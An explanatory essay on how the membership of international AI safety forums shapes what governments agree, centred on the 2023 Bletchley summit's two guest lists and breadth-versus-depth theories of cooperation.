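# Inclusive and Exclusive AI Safety Forums: How Membership Shapes What Governments Agree

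## AI forums, their members and what an invitation decides

An AI safety forum is a meeting or standing body in which governments discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and try to agree on a response. The organisers of each forum have to decide who can take part. The British government hosted the first summit on the risks of the most capable models at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. In the same years, the Group of Seven (G7), a club of large, rich democracies, wrote a code of conduct for AI developers, the United Nations opened a dialogue on AI to all its members, and the United States and China each began recruiting partners for their own bodies.

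Governments argue more about inviting China than about any other country. The United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has roughly 15 per cent, according to figures from the UN's scientific panel on AI cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026). An agreement without China therefore leaves out the second-largest concentration of the machines that companies use to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. If China joins, the agreement has to suit two governments that compete over the same technology.

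International AI governance is a crowded "regime complex", the political science term for a set of overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists the UN and its cultural agency UNESCO, the G7, the BRICS group of emerging economies, the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union), technical standards bodies, the AI summits, and the AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Several of those institutes have since changed their names. Membership overlaps even across political divides. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on technology supply chains, in June 2026, and three weeks later it helped found China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing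 World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

Nearly everything these bodies produce is soft law, such as declarations, principles and codes that no court can enforce. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which sorts the international instruments by legal force, identifies one binding instrument, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI. It has been open for signature since September 2024, and its signatories include the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States. A state risks little by signing a nonbinding text, so a long list of signatures on one is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks.

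An inclusive forum is open to states with opposed interests or political systems, including rivals. In an exclusive forum, or club, the members choose who may join and keep others out. Clubs mostly consist of like-minded states, the diplomatic term for governments that regard each other as sharing values or security interests. An election can change which states count as like-minded. A forum's entry gate is the test a state must pass to join, which may be shared values, technical capability, region, or simply being a state.

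### Degrees of taking part

An invitation alone commits nobody. Зеркало.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ* relays a report from Brussels that China has asked the European Commission to join WAICO. No EU state was a member at the time, and the EU had already signed up to Pax Silica. A meeting can also have more than one guest list, as Bletchley did.

Attendance is a stronger sign of commitment, though how strong depends on who attends. When the UN convened all 193 member states in Geneva in July 2026 for the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office. At the G7 summit in Évian the month before, France included India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in the discussions, but the summit's declarations came from the G7 leaders alone.

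Most of the influence over an agreement comes from drafting it, and much of the drafting happens before the forum meets. Natorski (2025) describes several cases in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The Netherlands prepared and negotiated the closing text of the first summit on military AI before the meeting in The Hague. At the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the South Korean chair steered the talks on AI principles towards something the United States could accept. Experts, companies and campaigners contributed to the early work on the Council of Europe convention, but governments then held the most sensitive stage in private at the request of the United States, which did not want states' positions to become public.

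In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) argue that poorer countries should help originate agreements, and that a seat on the sidelines or a chance to sign the finished text is a poor substitute. Countries that negotiate an agreement do not always sign it, and those that support one have not always helped to shape it. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay all took part in negotiating the convention, but none had signed it by July 2025. Conversely, the Friends Group of the G7's Hiroshima Process on AI has grown to 54 states and the EU, most of which had no vote on the principles and code of conduct they now support.

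Governments also keep control over how they implement what they agree. The G7 left room in its code for governments to "take their unique approaches to implementing these actions", and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) made clear that its AI guide does not override any member's national law. Natorski finds that, in general, states keep the decisive voice from the agenda through to implementation, however many companies and civil society groups they consult. A report that "China signed" or that "the Americans were there" therefore describes one stage of a longer process, and often not the most important stage.

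### What the guest list decides

Membership most clearly affects which topics anyone can raise. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the United States and nine Pax Silica partners signed a declaration in November 2026. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) The signatories promised coordinated action against "economic coercion" and "non-market policies and practices", and joint work to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. The United States has made these complaints about China for years, and the same agenda would be unlikely with Chinese diplomats in the room.

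Inviting every government shifts the agenda toward capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack the skills, computers and institutions to use AI. Before the Geneva dialogue the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions, and Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The governments' preference isn't surprising, because few of the 193 have a frontier developer to supervise and nearly all worry about access. Safety was one of four themes on the Geneva agenda.

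The choice of participants also limits an agreement's depth, meaning how far it requires members to depart from what they would have done anyway. Many forums work by consensus, so a text passes only if no participant objects, and the least willing participant sets the limit. If ten governments would accept compulsory testing of new models but an eleventh would accept only a promise to exchange views, all eleven will promise only to exchange views. On this reasoning, adding a participant can lower the maximum depth or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it.

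That conclusion assumes that each government's limit stays the same whoever else takes part, which may well be false. A government that refuses to restrain its own laboratories while a rival's are unrestrained might accept restraint if the rival did too. Inviting the rival could then deepen the agreement. Much of the dispute between supporters of inclusive and exclusive forums is about how often governments are in this position.

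Not every forum applies the consensus rule strictly. France opened the closing statement of the Paris summit in February 2025 for endorsement, and more than 60 countries endorsed it, but the United States and the United Kingdom, two of the states that matter most for frontier AI, refused. The hosts kept their wording. Under a strict consensus rule, they would have had to change it or end the summit without a statement.

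A government will share some information only with those it trusts. Details of how a model helps an attacker, or of how to get around a safeguard, are useful to both defenders and attackers. Rivals may still share some information. Before the November 2026 meeting of the American and Chinese leaders in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would work out ways to warn each other about AI safety problems and to share methods of testing advanced systems. Bessent had discussed an emergency channel for reporting serious incidents with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in September, but it was still not running in mid-November. Until then the two governments had relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials.

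Finally, the guest list determines whose acceptance of the result the organisers can claim. Asked about the Pax Silica declaration, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that the technology should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings. That objection may be self-interested, but ten signatories still cannot commit an eleventh state. How much this matters depends on the problem. Some dangers are weakest-link risks, where the least careful actor determines the level of risk. If one careless release is enough to make a dangerous capability widely available, restraint elsewhere achieves little. Outsiders' acceptance matters much less when partners are securing a supply chain among themselves.

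### Size and alignment

People who favour "small groups" tend to mean both that few states take part and that those states get along. The diplomatic word "minilateral" means only that few states take part, whether or not they are allies. A forum can be small or large, and its members may or may not get along, which gives four kinds of forum.

| | Broadly aligned | Opposed or mixed |
|---|---|---|
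| **Few states** | G7 | Talks between the United States and China |
| **Many states** | Council of Europe AI convention | New Delhi summit |

The usual comparison is between the G7 and a gathering like the one in New Delhi. The two differ both in size and in how closely their members are aligned, so if the G7 agrees on more, nobody can tell which difference explains it.

The cases of a small forum with a weak outcome and a large forum with a strong one are more informative. The talks between Washington and Beijing have only two parties, the fewest a negotiation can have. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in September 2026. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation that uses AI, according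 to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That is a statement of principle, in the words of one side. The Council of Europe's 46 members drafted a binding treaty, together with observers such as the United States, Canada and Japan and six further states.

This is far from a controlled test, because the convention deals with human rights, where most of the drafters already shared a body of law, whereas the American and Chinese leaders were discussing military force. A treaty text is also a smaller achievement if few states join it, and Okolo and Raji count 16 signatories by July 2025. Still, the comparison should be enough to reject the idea that agreement depends on having few participants.

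The number of members is also a poor guide to an agreement's breadth, which can mean how many states it covers or how much of the relevant AI development. By the UN panel's figures, a deal between the United States and China would cover about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest 500 AI supercomputers, while an agreement among all other states would cover about 10 per cent. The share of computing power is the better measure for risks from frontier models, though an imperfect one because models spread after release. The number of states matters more for questions of access or of how ordinary public services use AI.

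### The main forums

The table below compares the principal forums. Its numbers count different acts at different dates, so they aren't a ranking. For example, 193 states attended a meeting in Geneva, while 28 participants signed a declaration at Bletchley. The counts for the OECD, Bletchley, Hiroshima and Paris come from Natorski, the count for the convention comes from Okolo and Raji, and those for Pax Silica, the UN dialogue and WAICO's founding come from Tanner and colleagues. WAICO's later total comes from a Russian news report, Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*.

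| Forum | Year | Host or leader | States | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI principles | 2019 | OECD | 47 adherents, including the EU | Adheres | Outside |
| Bletchley summit | 2023 | United Kingdom | 28 signatories | Signed | Signed |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | 2023 | Japan | 7 members; 54 states in the Friends Group | Member | Outside |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 2024 | Council of Europe | 16 signatories (July 2025) | Signed | Outside |
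| Paris summit | 2025 | France | More than 60 signatories | Took part, refused to sign | Signed |
| Pax Silica | 2025 | United States | 24 signatories (June 2026) | Leads | Outside |
| UN Global Dialogue | 2026 | United Nations | 193 participants | Took part at working level | Took part |
| WAICO | 2026 | China | 29 founding signatories; 38 by November | Outside | Leads |
| US–China talks | 2026 | Both | 2 | Took part | Took part |

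The summits in Seoul (2024) and New Delhi (2026) belong to the series that began at Bletchley. New Delhi comes up again, with Paris, in the discussion of what happens when everyone is invited.

### An attempt to score openness

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, tried to put numbers on who may enter these bodies and what the bodies are for. They chose 15 prominent instruments and institutions from a field of more than a hundred and read each one's founding document. For each they recorded the entry gate and placed its breadth of membership on a scale from 0 (a club) to 1 (universal). They also scored how much weight the document gives to various principles, at 0, 0.5 or 1 apiece, and combined five of these into an index:

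orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A negative score means that a body leans towards rights and safety, and a positive score means that it leans towards sovereignty and development. Five of their results illustrate this.

| Instrument | Entry gate | Breadth | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO (as proposed) | Open to any state | 1.00 | +2.0 |
| BRICS statement on AI | "Club" | 0.40 | +2.0 |
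| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | Open to any state | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| Bletchley | "Club" | 0.60 | −1.0 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | Shared values | 0.30 | −1.5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that bodies which screen their members for shared values concentrate on rights and safety, while those open to everyone give more room to sovereignty and development. If that is right, choosing how a forum admits members also means choosing its agenda, and a government that wants a forum both universal and centred on safety will find few examples.

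The pattern is plausible, but the scores are weak evidence for it. They are the team's own judgements, and no second group has scored the documents independently to check them. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and they scored WAICO from China's statements of intent, before any state had signed its founding agreement. The index is also unbalanced. It adds three terms and subtracts two, so a document that gave full weight to all five principles would score +1, on the side of sovereignty and development, when intuitively it should sit in the middle.

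The link between open membership and a development agenda is even weaker. Only four of the 15 instruments are open to any state, and two of those are China's. The other two are the UN dialogue, which scores zero, and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which scores +1.0. The BRICS statement has the same orientation as WAICO but less than half its breadth. The scores therefore fit about as well with the explanation that a body's agenda follows from who leads it, regardless of its membership rules.

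Bletchley, with 28 signatories, scores 0.60 for breadth, while the OECD principles, with 47 adherents, score 0.50, so breadth is not a count of members. It also does not measure whether rivals are present. China signed the Bletchley declaration, yet the team labels Bletchley a "club", a term that is not among the four entry gates the team defines.

Natorski classifies the Hiroshima Process as open, because any interested government may associate itself with the result, while Guey and colleagues describe it as a club with a values test. Both descriptions are accurate, because the seven G7 governments decide what the Hiroshima texts contain and dozens of others may support them afterwards.

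## The Bletchley summit: one meeting with two guest lists

The British government announced its 2023 AI summit as a gathering of like-minded countries, then invited China to part of it. On 1 November, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed on the Bletchley Declaration. On 2 November, a smaller group that did not include China backed a statement on testing new AI models. Because the host, venue and broad subject stayed the same, Bletchley allows a fairer comparison of inclusive and exclusive forums than most cases do. The comparison still falls some way short of fair, because much besides the guest list changed between the two days.

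### From "like-minded countries" to an invitation

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the summit around a visit to Washington in June 2023. Downing Street called it an opportunity for "like-minded countries", though his spokesman denied that it was an alliance against China and Russia, according to City AM's *Sunak in DC*. *Invite China to your AI summit, senior Tory MPs tell Rishi Sunak* (Devlin, 2023) quoted two senior MPs from Sunak's Conservative Party who asked almost at once for China to come. Tobias Ellwood, who chaired the House of Commons defence committee, made the weakest-link argument in its simplest form, saying that borders would not contain the threat, so the rules needed everyone's support from the start. Alicia Kearns, who chaired the foreign affairs committee, wanted to seek global standards too, but she also wanted Britain to understand China's AI capabilities better,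 which would be a reason to invite China even if it agreed to nothing.

Garfinkel and Heim, in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, described the summit as a possibly "fleeting opportunity" to bring China into the global governance of AI. Japan, however, thought it too early to include China in top-level discussions before the G7 had reached some agreement of its own, according to a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times relayed.

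Bradford (2023), a legal scholar, called the trade-off obvious. She argued that a global approach without China would have only a limited impact, but that with China attending, the summit could no longer discuss how governments use AI to watch their own citizens, or any other subject that mainly concerns democracies. Her second claim, a prediction about the agenda, can be checked against the texts from the two days.

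The decision to invite China became harder to defend at home in September, when news broke that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher in March on suspicion of spying for Beijing. He denied the allegations, and the case later collapsed, as Full Fact's *What did James Cleverly say about China when he was foreign secretary?* notes. The news led some Conservative MPs to demand that the government formally classify China as a "threat", but HuffPost UK reported that Sunak would go no further than "epoch-defining challenge". The affair had nothing to do with AI. If true, the allegations would have been a good reason to limit what Chinese officials could learn at a meeting, but a weaker reason to refuse to talk to them at all.

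On 19 September the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed that Britain had invited China anyway. VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit* quotes his statement that the government could not protect the public from AI's risks if it excluded one of the technology's leading nations. Days later, at the United Nations in New York, the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the Financial Times: "I don't think we can have meaningful multilateralism without engaging with China." He said he was clear about China's national security implications, and that differences with less liberal states should not rule out engagement. He also admitted that the government was still "working through" what part China would play in the summit.

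Paul Scully, a junior minister, repeated Cleverly's reasoning in a written answer to Parliament on 17 October. The answer, *China* (Scully, 2023), gave misuse leading to biological or cyber-attacks as an example of the risks the summit would address. The example helps his case because both kinds of attack can cross borders.

However, if some dangers depend on what Chinese developers do, China has to join an agreement at some point, but that doesn't mean it has to attend the first meeting. Britain could have settled a position with its allies and approached Beijing afterwards, which seems to be roughly what Japan wanted.

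A week before the summit, Sunak (2023) made a more careful claim in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, saying there could be no serious strategy without "at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers". This required only an attempt, so a refusal from Beijing would not have shown him to be wrong, and it would have done Britain little harm beyond some embarrassment.

Britain's standing also gave it a reason to want China there. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) pointed out that several G7 leaders were expected to miss the summit. China's attendance would make the event look more significant and help Britain claim a leading role in AI governance. This interest does not make the ministers' stated reasons false.

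### The objections

Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, wrote to him in the last week of October and asked him to reconsider his invitation to China. In the letter, quoted in HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*, she wrote that Beijing sees AI "as a means of state control and a tool for national security", and so has a fundamentally different attitude to it from the West. She added that "no reasonable person" would expect China to keep to anything agreed at such a summit, given its attitude to international law, and that she preferred to work with allies.

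Truss also accused the government of inconsistency. In 2020 Dowden, then digital secretary, had decided to remove equipment from the Chinese company Huawei from Britain's 5G networks. *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* quotes her view that the concerns behind that decision "should have informed decisions about invitations".

The Huawei comparison is the weakest part of the letter. Huawei's equipment would have sat inside British networks for years, whereas a conference delegate gets a speaking slot and some informal conversations. The letter's point about compliance is better, but it mostly lowers the value of an agreement with China and doesn't show that making one would do harm. If a text requires very little of its supporters, an unreliable government has few commitments to break. For the letter to justify exclusion, inviting China must also do some harm, such as giving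 Beijing legitimacy, leaking information or weakening the text.

Other Conservatives disagreed about whether China should have been invited. *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) quotes Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, who called the invitation "astonishing" and said that engaging with China "only makes us look weak". Bob Seely, an MP who had pushed for a tougher stance on Beijing, thought the invitation was broadly good news because shutting China out before the conversation had started made no sense to him. He did see a risk that China would learn what everyone else was doing and then go its own way. The two men were equally suspicious of China, and their disagreement seems to come down to whether they saw an invitation as a reward or as a way of finding things out.

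### Which sessions China could attend

The government responded by dividing the programme. Forrest and Devlin reported that Chinese officials would take part on the first day but would not be invited to the second, when like-minded countries would meet. That day, Sunak would convene a small group, while the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, would lead ministerial meetings. As the summit opened, Dowden said on television that like-minded countries would work together in some sessions, and that it might not be appropriate for China to join them. The arrangement partly addressed Seely's worry about information, while letting Sunak say he had engaged with all the leading powers.

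Beijing had objected to this kind of treatment in advance. *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023), an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, called it "ludicrous" that a Chinese delegation should wait for the decisions of like-minded countries. The editorial blamed American objections for China's limited role but offered no evidence.

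China accepted the invitation all the same. Dowden confirmed this on 26 October but said he would "wait and see" who turned up, according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023). He had some reason to be cautious, because nine days earlier the United States had tightened its controls on selling advanced AI chips to China, and a day later President Xi Jinping had announced a Chinese initiative on AI governance. Chatham House thought Beijing was leaving room for a late withdrawal.

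Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, attended and shared a stage with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, at the opening session. His delegation called for greater representation for developing countries in AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*. Henshall (2023), in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, reported that Wu also defended the open release of AI models and said that all nations have the right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel, of the Washington think tank the Center for a New American Security, took the remark about rights as an allusion to the chip controls. China therefore used the summit to press its own complaints, and then agreed to the declaration.

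Wu's part in the second day is less clear. He did not appear in the official handshakes or the group photograph. When a journalist asked Sunak at a press conference why he had excluded China, Sunak didn't answer directly. The next day, Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reported the Chinese science ministry's statement that Wu had attended a top-level ministerial meeting on 2 November. The ministry told Reuters to ask the British government about the arrangements. A British spokesperson declined to comment on any individual country.

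The headline has China in the leaders' meeting, but the ministry's claim would also fit if Donelan's ministerial meetings ran alongside Sunak's small group, since Wu could have attended the first without being in the second. The British chair's summary records that digital ministers committed to working together on a scientific report, and all the countries present welcomed that project. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, supports the same reading. It describes the next summit as using the Bletchley invitation list, with China invited only to the ministerial meeting. This doesn't prove where Wu was on 2 November, but it suggests that attendance differed more by session than by day, and that "China was there on day one and absent on day two" is probably too simple.

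### The two texts compared

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) contains the text from 1 November, and the government's *Safety Testing* (2023) contains the text from 2 November. The table compares their main provisions.

| | Declaration, 1 November | Testing statement, 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| **Supporters** | 28 countries and the EU, including China | 10 countries, the EU and 10 company names |
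| **Form** | Joint declaration | Statement by the British chair |
| **Dangers** | Misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Risks to national security, public safety and society |
| **Who tests** | Developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing | Governments have an increasing role in seeing that outside evaluators test models developed in their countries |
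| **When** | Across the life of an AI system | Before and after release |
| **Sharing** | Developers encouraged to be open about their plans to measure and reduce harmful capabilities | Governments plan to share test results with countries where the model will be in use, where this is safe |
| **Partners** | An "internationally inclusive" research network | Governments with "aligned interests and relevant capabilities" |
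| **Next step** | Another meeting in 2024 | A British institute ready to assess the next generation of models |

The wider group was at least as blunt about the dangers themselves. Its declaration refers to the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Two weeks earlier, Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, had reported that Sunak wanted countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". China agreed to nearly the same phrase. The British may have given up other wording to get it, but there is no sign that a rival's presence weakened the text on this point.

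The declaration contains much less on action. The countries agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, "recognising our approaches may differ". They called for suitable measurements and testing tools, and for more expertise within governments. Nobody committed to examining models before their release. The text also has a good deal about development, including help for poorer countries to build AI capacity. China had asked for developing countries to have more of a say, but Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria or Rwanda, which all attended, might have asked for the same, so it would be a mistake to attribute that passage to Chinese influence.

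The smaller group went further on testing. Until then, as Sunak complained, only the companies that made new models tested them for safety. The governments on the second list accepted that they had a growing role in arranging outside tests, and that these should happen before and after release. They planned to invest in their own testing capability, exchange staff and work towards shared methods.

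Even so, the promise is weaker than its publicity suggests. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) says the participants "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release, but in the testing statement they "recognised the importance" of governments and developers collaborating on tests. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs three times in each text. Companies would face no penalty for refusing a test and could still sell a model that failed one.

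Bradford's prediction about the agenda was half right. As she expected, the declaration does not mention government surveillance. The testing statement does not mention it either, although China was not one of its supporters. The British had already narrowed the summit to the safety of frontier models, which may explain the omission better than China's presence does.

When the summit closed, Sunak (2023) recalled in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* that some people had opposed inviting China at all and that others had thought it would never agree to anything. "Both were wrong," he said. He was right about the second group, since China agreed to the declaration. The declaration does much less to answer the first group. Truss had predicted that China would sign things and then ignore them, and the text contains too few obligations to show whether she was right.

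### Did the smaller group go further because it was smaller?

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU agreed on research and more meetings. Ten countries and the EU then agreed on a role for governments in testing. The shorter list may not explain the difference, because companies also backed the testing statement. If we count each company as a participant, the second list has 21 entries, compared with 29 on the first. That is a modest reduction, and several other things changed at the same time.

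Who took part probably mattered most. Eight of the ten listed companies are American, Mistral AI is French, and Google DeepMind, though American-owned, is based in London. The United States, France and the United Kingdom could therefore have made the central promise on their own, which was to see that someone tests the models developed at home. The other seven countries and the EU had none of the listed companies to supervise, yet they did not prevent the agreement, and Chile or Kenya probably would not have either. On this evidence, having the right governments in the room helped, but keeping the number small does not seem to have made much difference.

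The second list also left out friendly countries. Besides China, it omits 17 countries that attended the first day, including the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland, though the Netherlands and Spain had some representation through the EU. It includes all seven G7 countries, plus Australia, Singapore and South Korea. Because Britain removed friendly states without large AI developers along with its main rival, the comparison can't isolate the effect of removing the rival.

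Rank also changed on the second day, when Sunak chaired the meeting himself and the US vice president, Kamala Harris, and the president of the European Commission took part. Singapore's prime minister was due to join by video at Sunak's personal invitation, according to *Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong's Participation in the AI Safety Summit* (2023), from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Leaders can usually promise money and new institutions more easily than ministers can. Reuters suggested that protocol may have kept Wu out of the public events because he was junior to the others there. Several G7 leaders missed the meeting, however, so the term "leader level" somewhat overstates its rank.

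The second text was also easier to agree on because it was a chair's statement. A joint declaration commits everyone to the same wording, so each government has a reason to contest it. In a chair's statement, the host reports what the participants acknowledged, so the governments and companies that put their names to it committed themselves to less.

Much of the groundwork for the testing plan was also in place before the summit. In his speech on 26 October, Sunak said that the leading companies had already given Britain "privileged access" to their models, and he announced the British AI safety institute that would do the testing. Seven developers published their safety policies the next day at the government's prompting. The chair's summary even cites the "existing close partnership" between these governments and companies to explain the testing plan. For Britain at least, the statement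 had little depth, because it added little to what the government had already planned.

Knowing whether Britain asked China to back the testing agreement would help settle the question more than any of these facts, but that isn't public. Reuters wrote that China "did not back" the agreement and that the Chinese ministry declined to say why. If China saw the text and refused, a consensus rule across the whole summit would have blocked the agreement, and the exclusive session was the only way to get it. If Britain never offered China the text, nobody knows what China would have accepted.

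Some of the clauses would have been easier for China to accept than others. Each government was to oversee the models developed in its own country under its own laws, and China, which already had detailed AI regulations, might well have accepted that. But Britain and the United States would have been reluctant to discuss shared methods for finding dangerous capabilities with China, whatever it was willing to sign, because the same methods can help an attacker. If exclusion made a difference at Bletchley, it was most likely in the discussion of these methods.

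The summit did not produce binding rules. Participants discussed much stronger measures throughout, including on the second day. Some suggested giving the companies' voluntary promises legal force. Others proposed requiring developers to prove a model safe before releasing it, or having governments begin testing while a model was still in training. They left all of this for later summits. If China did not attend the second-day session, it can't have been the obstacle there. The UK, as host, may have been one of the reluctant parties, since Sunak had said the week before that "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate."

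### What followed within a year

The declaration's supporters had promised research and further talks, and both followed within seven months. South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit in May 2024, and an interim version of the international scientific report came out as the summit opened, according to CSIS. All the countries at Bletchley had welcomed the report and, according to Sunak, committed to nominating experts for it. The report is the clearest product of the longer guest list, since a panel drawn only from allies could not have had the same standing. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

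The declaration left open how Britain and China would work together afterwards. Almost a year later, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) was still arguing for "carefully scoped" engagement between the two on AI systems that terrorists or other non-state groups might misuse, or that might escape control. Sunak met less opposition from his own party than the October letters had suggested. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, judged a week after the summit that he had survived the controversy.

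It's hard to give the testing statement much credit for its visible results, the British and American AI safety institutes. Sunak had announced the British institute a week earlier, and in September Dowden had already told the Financial Times that the government's AI taskforce could become a permanent body. The second day added public support from other governments and from the companies whose models the institutes would need to see.

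The hosts then invited some industry leaders to the Seoul summit to explain how they were fulfilling the commitments made at Bletchley, according to the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). It is harder to tell from the statement whether each company handed over its models before release. The statement names no models, sets no deadline for the companies and requires no public report, so outsiders depend on what the institutes and the companies choose to publish.

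## Do smaller groups agree on more? The theory of breadth and depth

Governments that want a strong agreement on AI seem to face a choice between including many states and asking a lot of a few. Political scientists call this the breadth-depth trade-off. Much research on international cooperation assumes it exists, as Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) point out in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* Bletchley's two texts fit the pattern, but they differed in too many ways besides the guest list to show that it holds in general. In a model, researchers can change one thing at a time, which makes it easier to see what the trade-off depends on.

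### An invented example

Suppose five states produce all the risk from some kind of AI. One leads the technology, one is its rival, and the other three are on good terms with the leader. All the figures here are invented. Depth runs from 0, where a state does only what it would have done anyway, to 10.

| State | Share of the risk | Greatest depth it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 50% | 6 |
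| Rival | 30% | 2 |
| State C | 10% | 8 |
| State D | 5% | 7 |
| State E | 5% | 6 |

An agreement's effect is its depth multiplied by the share of the risk that its members produce. If all five have to accept the same text, the rival holds them to a depth of 2, and the effect is 2 × 100% = 2.0. If the other four, who produce 70% of the risk, meet without the rival, they can agree on a depth of 6, and the effect is 6 × 70% = 4.2, more than twice as much.

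With the same depths, the club would do worse than the full group only if the rival's share exceeded two thirds. The club could also lose its lead if the rival reacted to being left out, perhaps by relaxing the rules for its own developers or by helping foreign companies avoid the club's rules. If the reaction undid more than about 52 per cent of the club's 4.2, inviting the rival would have been better.

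The whole gain comes from removing the one state with a low limit, not from having fewer members. If the four also dropped State D, the depth would stay at 6 and the effect would fall to 3.9. A host therefore needs to know what each government would accept, but governments have reasons to hide that while they are bargaining.

### Why deep promises are harder to keep

The example assumes that states do what they promise. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, explained why this assumption becomes less safe as agreements get deeper. They were responding to what they called the "managerial school", a group of scholars who had found that states mostly comply with treaties even with little enforcement. These scholars attributed the remaining violations to unclear texts, governments that lack the means to comply, and uncontrollable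 social or economic changes.

Downs and colleagues replied that states choose which treaties to make. They compared this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes, because it has switched to easier music. A good record of compliance may likewise show only that the treaties required little. To judge the record, we need to know each treaty's depth. They admitted they could measure depth only crudely, since nobody can observe what states would have done without the treaty.

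Their model has two states that each charge a 100 per cent tariff on the other's goods. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other keeps its word. Only retaliation deters cheating. The injured state retaliates by abandoning the treaty for some number of periods. As the agreed cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent needs the threat of two periods of retaliation. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

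These percentages depend on the payoffs that the team chose and on how much states care about the future, so they don't carry over to AI, but the general result might. If a government promises to delay a powerful model until outside testers have finished with it, a longer delay costs its companies more and gives the government a stronger reason to cheat, so the other parties need a larger threat to deter cheating. None of the main AI forums has such a threat. On this theory, we should expect their agreements to be shallow no matter how exclusive their membership is.

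The historical evidence in the paper is mixed. In trade and European integration, stronger enforcement came with deeper commitments. But Downs and colleagues accepted that some arms treaties from the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without any provision for enforcement. They doubted how much of the change was due to the treaties, because the Soviet system was collapsing at the time. They also said their argument fails if most problems that treaties address give states little reason to cheat.

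Retaliation is also harder to organise in a group than between two states. If three governments share an agreement and one breaks it, the other two may have to suspend their own cooperation to punish the third. Each extra member whose reliability is in doubt makes this more likely. This lends some support to Liz Truss's objection to inviting China, which was that Beijing would not keep its word. But the model applies to friends and rivals alike, so an ally with a strong commercial reason to cheat is also a risk.

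### When to restrict membership

In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal used this kind of reasoning to suggest when states should keep a body small. They called their claims conjectures because they had not formally derived them.

Some theorists expect tighter membership where states have strong reasons to cheat. A club works best in these cases if it can reserve the benefits of cooperation for its members, because states then have to contribute to get them. A military alliance can withhold protection from outsiders, but all states benefit from a repaired ozone layer whether or not they helped repair it.

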